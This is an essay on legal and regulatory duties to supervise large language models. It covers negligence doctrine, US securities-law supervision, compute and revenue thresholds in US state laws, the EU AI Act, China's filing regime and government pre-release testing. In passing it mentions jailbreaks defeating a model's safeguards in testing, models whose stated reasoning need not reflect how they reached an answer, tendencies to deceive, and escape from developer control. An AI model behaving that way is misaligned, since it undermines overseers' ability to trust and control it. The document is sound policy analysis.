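# Reasonable supervision of large language models: what it can require of states, developers and institutions

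## What a duty to supervise is, and what makes supervision reasonable

A duty to supervise is an obligation, under law or professional rules, to watch over a company, a person or a system, with the power to get information and act on it. Bank regulators, senior lawyers and the managers of brokerage firms have long had such duties. Lawmakers, regulators and professional bodies now extend them to large language models. They often ask for "reasonable" supervision but seldom explain how much watching that means or who should do it.

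A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words should come next. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, runs it through an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights to improve the predictions. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer the developer wants. Nobody writes out the rules by which the finished model works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, filters and web access. An agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a memory, to work towards a goal without approval of each step. A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which can include enlisting other agents and making payments,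 according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026).

Several organisations usually stand between a model's training and its effect on anyone. The developer trains it. Other companies may adapt it for a particular trade. A deployer, such as a bank, a hospital or a law firm, puts it to use in its own work or service. Last comes the person affected, perhaps a loan applicant or a patient, who may never have touched the model. (Names vary. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls the developer a "provider", and Reed and colleagues call the deployer a "user".)

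A duty to supervise is hard to draft for this supply chain because knowledge and control are split between different parties. The developer knows some of the ways its model fails, and a bank in Frankfurt knows how it uses the model, but neither knows what the other knows. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why suppliers don't pass warnings down the chain: they keep what they know confidential, they never noticed the risk, or the risk arises only once two suppliers' components interact. Most regulation nonetheless puts the whole duty on the deployer, which is then responsible for some risks it can neither see nor change.

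### The state and the institution

State supervision means that a public authority oversees developers or deployers. It is modelled on bank supervision, in which examiners can read internal documents, interview staff and demand changes before anything has gone wrong. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills describes supervision as powers to gather information plus discretion to act on it, and recommends it for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Existing American law is more limited. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, and California's SB 53 both work mainly through disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). That is closer to gathering information than to having discretion over what a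 developer may do next.

Institutional supervision is how a firm, school, hospital, court or profession oversees the models its own people use. A company's legal department might write a policy that lists the permitted tools, explains what staff may do with them and sets penalties for misconduct. ACC Docket, a publication for in-house lawyers, treats such a policy as one way for those lawyers to meet their own duty of supervision.

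States and institutions have access to different information. A state can compel a developer to open its files, which a hospital can't do, but the hospital can read what the model wrote about a particular patient, which no ministry will do at scale. A state can also supervise how well institutions supervise, as the US does with brokerage firms under its securities law.

### Outcomes, care and process

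An outcome duty requires a result, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. European data protection law works this way. Whoever decides why and how to process personal data must process it lawfully and be able to demonstrate that they do. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited ChatGPT. As Reed and colleagues read the case, the service was putting personal data into its answers without any legitimate ground, and it did not matter that no human had chosen to include the data. In an earlier Dutch case, the tax authority used a scoring system, not a language model, that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

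A duty of care requires sensible precautions, not a guaranteed result. According to the summary in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, Australian privacy guidance recommends that developers take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy in generative models, including language models. A developer that takes those steps has followed the recommendation even if its model misstates someone's criminal record.

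A process duty is a list of things to do. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document its training and testing and pass information to the companies that adapt it. Article 26 of the same act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, look after the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend use if risks emerge. Deployers must use judgment to carry out these duties, for example in deciding what "competent" oversight means for a given system. Reed and colleagues therefore class most of them as duties of care carried out through procedures, but treat the duty to suspend as absolute.

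Colorado's legislature has tried both approaches. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a law firm's summary, reports that the new law drops the care duty and the annual impact assessments, keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It covers technology that processes personal data and generates recommendations, rankings or scores for consequential decisions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). On its face, this includes a language model that ranks job applicants.

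A list of required steps is easier for a company to plan for, and for an inspector to check, than a standard of care. But an inspector can confirm that testing took place without asking whether the tests were any good. Whether the list makes anyone safer therefore depends on how well its drafters guessed, years earlier, which steps would matter.

Outcome duties seem to avoid this problem, since the regulator need only look at what happened, but Reed and colleagues argue that these duties become less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies state or imply that a firm which followed it will only have to put things right for the future. Regulators also require firms to run governance systems, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks. These systems can only reduce risk, so regulators find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for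 an isolated failure. The result is something like "due diligence", which Reed and colleagues place rather above reasonable care and some way short of an absolute obligation.

The argument is persuasive about penalties but less so about the duty itself. Its main support is the published policy of two British regulators, one of which, the Information Commissioner's Office, keeps the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases. The Italian and Dutch authorities did not relax their view of what counted as a breach. A hospital under an outcome duty should therefore expect a regulator to find a breach whenever the model produces the forbidden result. The hospital's precautions will mostly affect how the regulator responds, and someone will still have to judge how good they were.

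### The price of a precaution

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in the online casebook H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists three primary factors for making that judgment in negligence cases: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would remove or reduce the risk. Defendants aren't faulted for harm that nobody could have foreseen, or for omitting a precaution whose burden was out of proportion to the risk.

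The algebraic version comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which was itself a case about how much watching is due. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Its attendant went ashore at five in the afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, a tug's crew who were moving other barges adjusted its lines badly, and it drifted off with five others. It struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and with nobody aboard to notice the leak, the barge sank. The court had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving it unattended.

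Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions on absent attendants and found no general rule in them. He explained why none was possible. The owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failure to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Each of these varies with time and place. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P. B includes the attendant's need to go ashore sometimes, since the barge, as Hand put it, "must not be the bargee's prison". The court therefore held only that, in a harbour full of wartime traffic and during the working hours of daylight, the owner should have had someone aboard unless there was an excuse.

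The court's division of the damages is at least as useful for supervision as its formula, because the owner bore a share only of the loss that an attendant could have helped to prevent. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from drifting, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests, so the owner recovered the collision damage in full. But an attendant could have found the leak and called for help from the tugs nearby, which had pumps, so the owner recovered only two-thirds of the damages for the sinking.

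Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft letters, and one letter in 500 contains an error that costs the customer £2,000. The expected loss is £4 a letter. If a clerk can read each letter for £3 and catch every error, the insurer has a duty to have the letters read. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the reading prevents £2 of loss at a cost of £3, so the insurer need not pay for it, though it may well have a duty to use a cheaper or better check. The formula therefore has to compare the burden of a precaution with the loss it prevents. Hand did not have to work out how much loss a precaution prevents because he was writing about "adequate" precautions.

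P, the probability of harm, is the hardest number to estimate for a language model. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or consistently answer correctly. A deployer can get a usable estimate for common errors by counting them in its own work. But it may never have seen a rare and severe error, and L, the size of the loss, can be so large for such errors that the answer depends on a probability nobody knows.

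### A statutory definition

The nearest thing to a definition of reasonable supervision in a statute is section 15(b)(4)(E) of the US Securities Exchange Act. It lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) censure a broker-dealer, a firm in the business of trading securities, or restrict, suspend or revoke its registration, if the firm or someone associated with it has "failed reasonably to supervise" a person who then broke securities law. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, also provides a defence. Nobody has failed in this duty if both of these conditions hold:

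- There were procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect, insofar as practicable," such a violation by that person.
- The supervisor reasonably carried out the duties that the procedures imposed, and had no reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with them.

Procedures are judged by what a sensible person would have expected of them beforehand, not by whether they worked, because a violation has always taken place by the time anyone pleads this defence. The phrase "insofar as practicable" limits the duty according to the burden of taking precautions, as B does in Hand's formula. Not knowing about the violation is not a defence by itself. JD Supra's *SEC Sanctions Broker-Dealer and Its CEO for Failing to Supervise an Employee* describes a case in which a firm and its chief executive did not admit to knowing of an employee's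 fraud. The SEC did not need to prove that they knew, because their failure to set up policies reasonably designed to prevent and detect the fraud was enough.

The statute's second condition concerns only compliance with the procedures, though people often paraphrase it more broadly as having no reason to think the procedures were failing. A supervisor whose staff follow a useless procedure therefore satisfies it. The procedure's uselessness counts only under the first condition, as a reason why nobody could have expected it to work.

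### Where the definition fits a model badly

The section concerns the supervision of "another person", so read literally it doesn't apply to a language model. It can apply as written when an employee sends out a model's false statement, because the employee is the person being supervised. A legislature would have to write a new law to cover a model that acts with no employee in between.

Written procedures are easy to carry over to models. A deployer can set out who checks what, keep records and name someone to answer for the system. It is harder to apply the phrase about what one would *reasonably expect* those procedures to prevent and detect. A manager of brokers has a fair idea of how and why brokers cheat, and can ask one to explain a strange trade. Both sources of expectation are poor for a model. Reed and colleagues observe that a breach by an agent gives little insight into whether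 the same service will do it again. A model will give a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but that account need not reflect how it reached the answer.

Testing a model before deployment reveals only some of its faults. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a deployer who chose such a model on its scores would have had no warning of the increase in errors.

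Some legal scholars reply that the law never required anyone to foresee the particular error. Nobody can predict which false citation a model will produce, but everyone in legal practice now knows that models produce them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues on technical grounds that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, so a lawyer who files an invented case can't claim it was unforeseeable. This seems right for supervisors, within limits. A rule that someone must look up every citation will catch false ones that nobody predicted, and following it takes little work. Rules like this help much less with an error of judgment in a long contract, where a proper check may take as much work as doing the task again, or with a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen.

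*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that the foreseeability of such failures as a class can establish that someone owed a duty of care, but denies that it settles how to divide fault among the parties who contributed to the result. Under the Exchange Act, the violator must be "subject to" the supervisor's supervision. A brokerage can retrain or dismiss a broker, whereas a hospital can stop using a model, and perhaps change its instructions, but usually can't correct the model itself.

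The compliance condition can still be applied to language models, but it loses some of its value. A reviewer who approves every draft without reading it has complied with a rule that a human must approve every draft, and the log will show a perfect record. Firms also have a perverse incentive to monitor as little as possible, because thorough monitoring produces evidence that they knew of a problem, while minimal monitoring lets them claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues describe this incentive for regulation generally. The duty to have procedures that *detect* violations counters it, but how strongly depends on what detection the regulator or court decides was practicable.

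It is also unclear what should count as a violation by a model. A broker either breaks a rule or doesn't, but much of a model's work falls under open standards such as competence. Judges apply those standards to people by imagining themselves in the person's place, which they can't do for a model. As an interim standard, Reed and colleagues suggest that a model should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that doctors could assess a medical model as they assess one another. This gives supervisors a target but doesn't identify which cases they should check, since a model that matches doctors on average may fail on cases that no doctor would get wrong.

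A person can check a draft before it is used, but an agent may send a payment before anyone reviews it. A procedure that only detects the error afterwards comes too late for that customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible to have a person review every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The developer would build the means to pause the agent and ask for human input, and the deployer would decide how to use them.

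## Choosing which models the state reviews, and reviewing them before release

A developer decides to release a model long before a deployer connects an agent that runs on it to its payment system. A state that wants to examine the model before release has to decide whether its rule covers models with some technical property, companies of a certain size, or high-stakes uses such as hiring and lending.

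### Models, companies or uses

Most laws on frontier models use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as their starting criterion for which models to cover. Summarising a series of expert workshops on the question in 2023, Toner and Fist listed three advantages of this measure. Among models of a given type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Regulators can define and check compute fairly easily. And because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts small developers.

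Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that compute is becoming a poor proxy for danger. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A later amendment added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it reasons. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Part of its capability came from computation during use, which a training threshold doesn't count.

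Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and legislators have to decide whether the compute used to generate that text counts. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so part of the training is repeated. A covered model might invent a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer these questions, but two states may answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold will favour whichever answer exempts it. Toner and Fist cite a precedent from finance, where American institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments.

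A legislature could choose models for review based directly on a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers can't yet agree on how to measure such properties. Worse, a developer that found one in its model would become subject to the law, which would give developers a reason not to look.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to cover companies instead of individual models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the set of models, and an official without technical training can understand a research budget. They compare developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Developers likewise keep running, altering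 and guarding their models after release. Drugs, by contrast, seldom become riskier after they leave the factory, so the United States regulates them product by product. Some AI risks, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee, also don't belong to any single model.

A rule for companies also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. The developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately whenever it makes a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

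Companies might try to avoid a rule for the biggest spenders by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this in banking and labour law, and it would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. But if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, the rule will miss most of the danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. The problem is already visible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter the model. Somebody who downloads one and trains away its refusals won't have a billion-dollar budget, so the rule won't cover them.

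The case for regulating uses is that the harm a model does often depends on how people use it. A benefits office can use a model to edit its letters or to decide who gets paid, and only the decision can leave a family without money. A rule on uses lets developers experiment and applies to models of any size. Toner and Fist note that discrimination and disinformation mostly don't come from the most advanced systems, so a rule covering only frontier models would miss most of these harms.

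Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses can burden far more people. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required all but small businesses to produce risk plans and impact assessments if their AI systems materially affected access to jobs, credit, insurance and much else. Its definition of a decision included the small steps towards one, so an employer might have owed an assessment for drafting a job description with a language model. This objection is largely to one definition, and a legislature can write a narrower one. They also object that a rule on uses leaves the deployer to deal with faults from training, such as a tendency to deceive users, and that problem is harder to fix by redrafting.

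The EU regulates both models and uses, but it has delayed some of its rules on uses. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. An EU bank that uses AI to assess credit therefore does not have to meet the deployer duties in Article 26 until December 2027. The amendments did not change the dates for the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

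### The thresholds in law

| Law | Models or services covered | Test for the heavier duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same | Same | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
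| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models | "Systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025 |
| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Capacity to sway public opinion or mobilise people | 15 August 2023 |

The three American laws match by design. New York's bill originally also had a $100 million cost test, but the legislature dropped it to conform to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

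These laws combine two of the targets. They use compute to identify the model and revenue to identify the company, and some duties concern the company's conduct generally, such as how it secures its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the weaknesses of a compute trigger.

Each threshold has gaps. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and still not be a "large frontier developer", because the test counts revenue. The spending test in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover it. Everywhere outside China, the rules can also miss capable small models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for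 longer. That is a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users, but the American laws give nobody that power.

Later modification escapes review for a different reason. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) adds the compute for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to the compute for the original run, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. On a plain reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a few days' training is not a frontier developer, because it used almost none of the compute itself. The European rule has a similar gap. The Commission's guidelines of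 July 2025 treat anyone who modifies a model as its new developer if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a safeguard takes far less.

A fixed threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. The department must prefer simple tests that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over any measure of what a model can do, so California may well keep an imperfect proxy because it is easy to administer.

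### Publishing a framework and a report

In the lightest form of pre-release review, the developer reviews its own model and must publish the results. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The document must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model.

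The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. Developers may include this information in the "system card" that many already publish with a model.

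"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gives thousands of patients slightly wrong doses falls outside the definition, though one might still want it tested carefully.

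A developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release. No official has to read it before then, and nobody can use the act to hold the model back. After release, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes no report, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to follow its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

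SB 53 comes closest to barring a release when it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain danger level, releasing one breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so as the law is written, a developer could loosen its framework, release the model and explain the change later. A precise promise also creates more legal risk for the developer than a vague one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves slightly less room for vagueness, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California asks only how the developer "approaches" them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include the level of detail and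 the choice of companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make in carrying out its law.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule than the state now has. Its June 2025 bill imposed a duty of care that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor, in signing the bill, complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The 2026 amendments replaced the whole article with text modelled on California's law.

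New York added a rule that, from January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule is less strict than a safety licence, because the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the article sets no safety test that a developer could fail. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs of the new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office's power to write rules and consider additional reporting requirements may be more important than the disclosure statement. Illinois requires a similar statement, which developers must renew every year instead of every two.

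All of these reports are tied to release, when a third party gets access to the model. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for months to write code or run experiments. The three states therefore require large developers to send the authorities a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement doesn't oblige developers to get anyone's agreement before internal use begins.

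### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

European law requires more of developers and gives officials more of the results. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since August 2025, these developers have had to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for this part of the Act. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

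Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission can receive this notice long before the model is finished. Under the act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, which answers one of the definitional questions above. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject that argument. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model against theft.

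The act doesn't define what counts as a good enough test. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

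Under that chapter the developer writes a framework, as in California, and a report on each model explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time of release, but may send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should generally have examined the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

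So a European official receives a reasoned argument about a particular model, while the Californian public receives a summary. But neither the act nor the code requires the developer to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later, but those powers are part of continuous inspection.

### Assessment by an outside body

A report is more credible if someone other than the developer has checked it. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A committee version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, delayed until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not require these audits.

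The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* specifies how an audit works. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the finished report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

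The auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and reports. That includes following the framework, so an auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but doesn't have to judge the test itself. The audit is also yearly and not timed to releases. If a developer releases a model the week after one audit closes, the next audit may not look at that release until almost a year later. The audit is useful evidence of a company's habits, but it is hardly a review before release. The evaluators in the EU's code come closer to that, since they examine the particular model before it is released.

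The Illinois dates also leave a gap. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives no later date for its transparency reports, but those reports must summarise assessments that large developers make under a framework Illinois doesn't require until 2028. Developers will probably use the framework they wrote for California.

### Testing by government scientists

Governments can also run their own tests. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The United States followed with a similar institute inside its standards agency, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

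In a pre-release review, the developer submits the model itself, usually by giving remote access to a near-final version. Government scientists then try to get dangerous help out of it, or set it tasks such as breaking into a computer system. They have knowledge that a company can't easily hire. Toner and Fist singled out nuclear technology and cybersecurity as fields where the state has particular expertise, and it is difficult to write a test for nuclear secrets without knowing them.

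The first joint test by the two institutes covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and whether its safeguards held. The American team found that publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, defeated most of the safeguards it tested. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published their results on 19 November. Anthropic had no obligation to delay the release or fix anything.

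In practice, the institutes began with no legal power to demand a model or delay one, and the time available for testing depended on the developer's launch plans. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline testing. The tests still give officials first-hand knowledge of models they would otherwise know only through company documents, and a state needs that knowledge to run the heavier forms of review.

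### Filing and security assessment in China

China's regulator reviews generative AI services before they reach the public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this to practically any general chatbot. The requirement applies to public services regardless of the model's size or the company's revenue. The measures don't cover research or purely internal use.

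The provider tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with material on its training data, safeguards and user terms. Officials there can prompt the model themselves before passing the file to the national office. The process often takes months. A provider that only builds on a model someone else has already filed can usually complete a simpler local registration.

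A Chinese technical document of February 2024 set the scores a model needed to pass, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document listed 31 risks, the first being content that violates "core socialist values", and required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The provider had to draw at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions is sensible, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

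These are the clearest pass marks any state has set for a language model, and they show what such marks can and can't establish. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000. A test of 1,000 similar questions has less than a one in ten chance of turning up even one:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

With a 90 per cent pass mark, the model would pass anyway. The test is good at measuring how often a model produces common kinds of output that the state dislikes, but it provides little information about rare failures. Most of its questions are unrelated to weapons or loss of control.

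Unlike the Western reviews, the Chinese filing can stop a release, because a covered service can't lawfully open to the public without it. The regulator still completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, so mandatory review before release doesn't have to halt an industry. It is unclear whether such review would be more burdensome in a country where the regulator had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court.

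### Licences

A full licence would add a standard that the model or the developer must meet and an authority that can refuse permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear power, with its site licences, constant inspection and operator training, at the strict end of what a rule for developers could involve, but they don't recommend it. For an AI model, the application would probably contain test results, a description of the safeguards and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers already send much of this to the EU's AI Office, but under a licence they would have to wait for a decision before releasing the model.

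Toner and Fist concluded in 2023 that it was too early for licensing. Developers had no mature practices that a regulator could turn into rules, there was no agreed set of tests, and agencies lacked staff who understood the models. A heavy burden would also encourage companies to build systems just outside the definition of what needed a licence. Toner and Fist preferred a registry of large models, which would help the state collect information and build expertise, and a requirement that developers report the tests they already ran. Regulators could make the good tests mandatory later. The American laws of 2025 and 2026 follow that advice fairly closely.

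Some of those obstacles are smaller now that frameworks and system cards are routine and governments have teams that test models. Setting a pass mark is still a problem. Without numerical assurances, an agency would have to grant or refuse licences on judgment, and companies with large legal departments would be best placed to contest its decisions.

The other difficulty is speed. The American drug regulator aims to decide a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. A ten-month review of o1 would have ended after its replacement was ready. Licensing the company, as a charter does for a bank, would avoid a wait for every model, but the state would then rely on inspections to detect whether a licensed company's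 next model was dangerous.

The argument for delaying release is strongest when release can't be undone. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter the next day, but once the weights are published, copies stay in circulation whatever a regulator orders. In Hand's formula, the burden of precaution is the same few months' delay in both cases, but the possible loss is greater with open weights because nobody can limit it by withdrawing the model. A legislature that wanted only a small licensing scheme could reasonably start with open-weight models.

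### One model in California, the EU and China

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it on 1 March 2027. The company has signed the EU's code, and a Chinese partner wants to offer Heron in a public chatbot.

The EU hears about Heron first. The company can work out from its plans that Heron will pass 10²⁵ operations early in training, so its notice may reach the Commission in mid-2026. California may learn something in the autumn, if the company starts using Heron internally and assesses the risk. The company then sends a summary of that assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services in the next quarterly batch.

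On 1 March the company posts its transparency report in California and sends the AI Office its longer model report, or an interim one. It releases Heron the same morning in San Francisco and Paris. If a reader in either office finds a flaw in the argument that afternoon, a few million people may already be using the model. Neither office has approved the release, though the AI Office has had most of a year to ask questions.

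In China, the partner prepares its question bank, runs the tests and submits the file to its provincial regulator. If it starts in March, it might launch the chatbot in the summer. The officials will have examined Heron's answers about politics most closely, and may have learned less about whether it can help someone make a weapon than the AI Office did.

Now suppose the company also trains a smaller model, Heron Mini, on answers that Heron wrote, using 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all. Mini can do most of what Heron does if given more time on each problem. California requires no report because Mini is far below 10²⁶ operations. The EU requires the ordinary documentation but does not presume systemic risk, though the Commission can still designate the model. In China, the partner must file Mini as it does Heron. If the company publishes Mini's weights, a stranger can remove its safeguards over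 a weekend, and none of the three jurisdictions will review the modified model unless that person offers it to the public in China.

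## Inspecting a developer continuously

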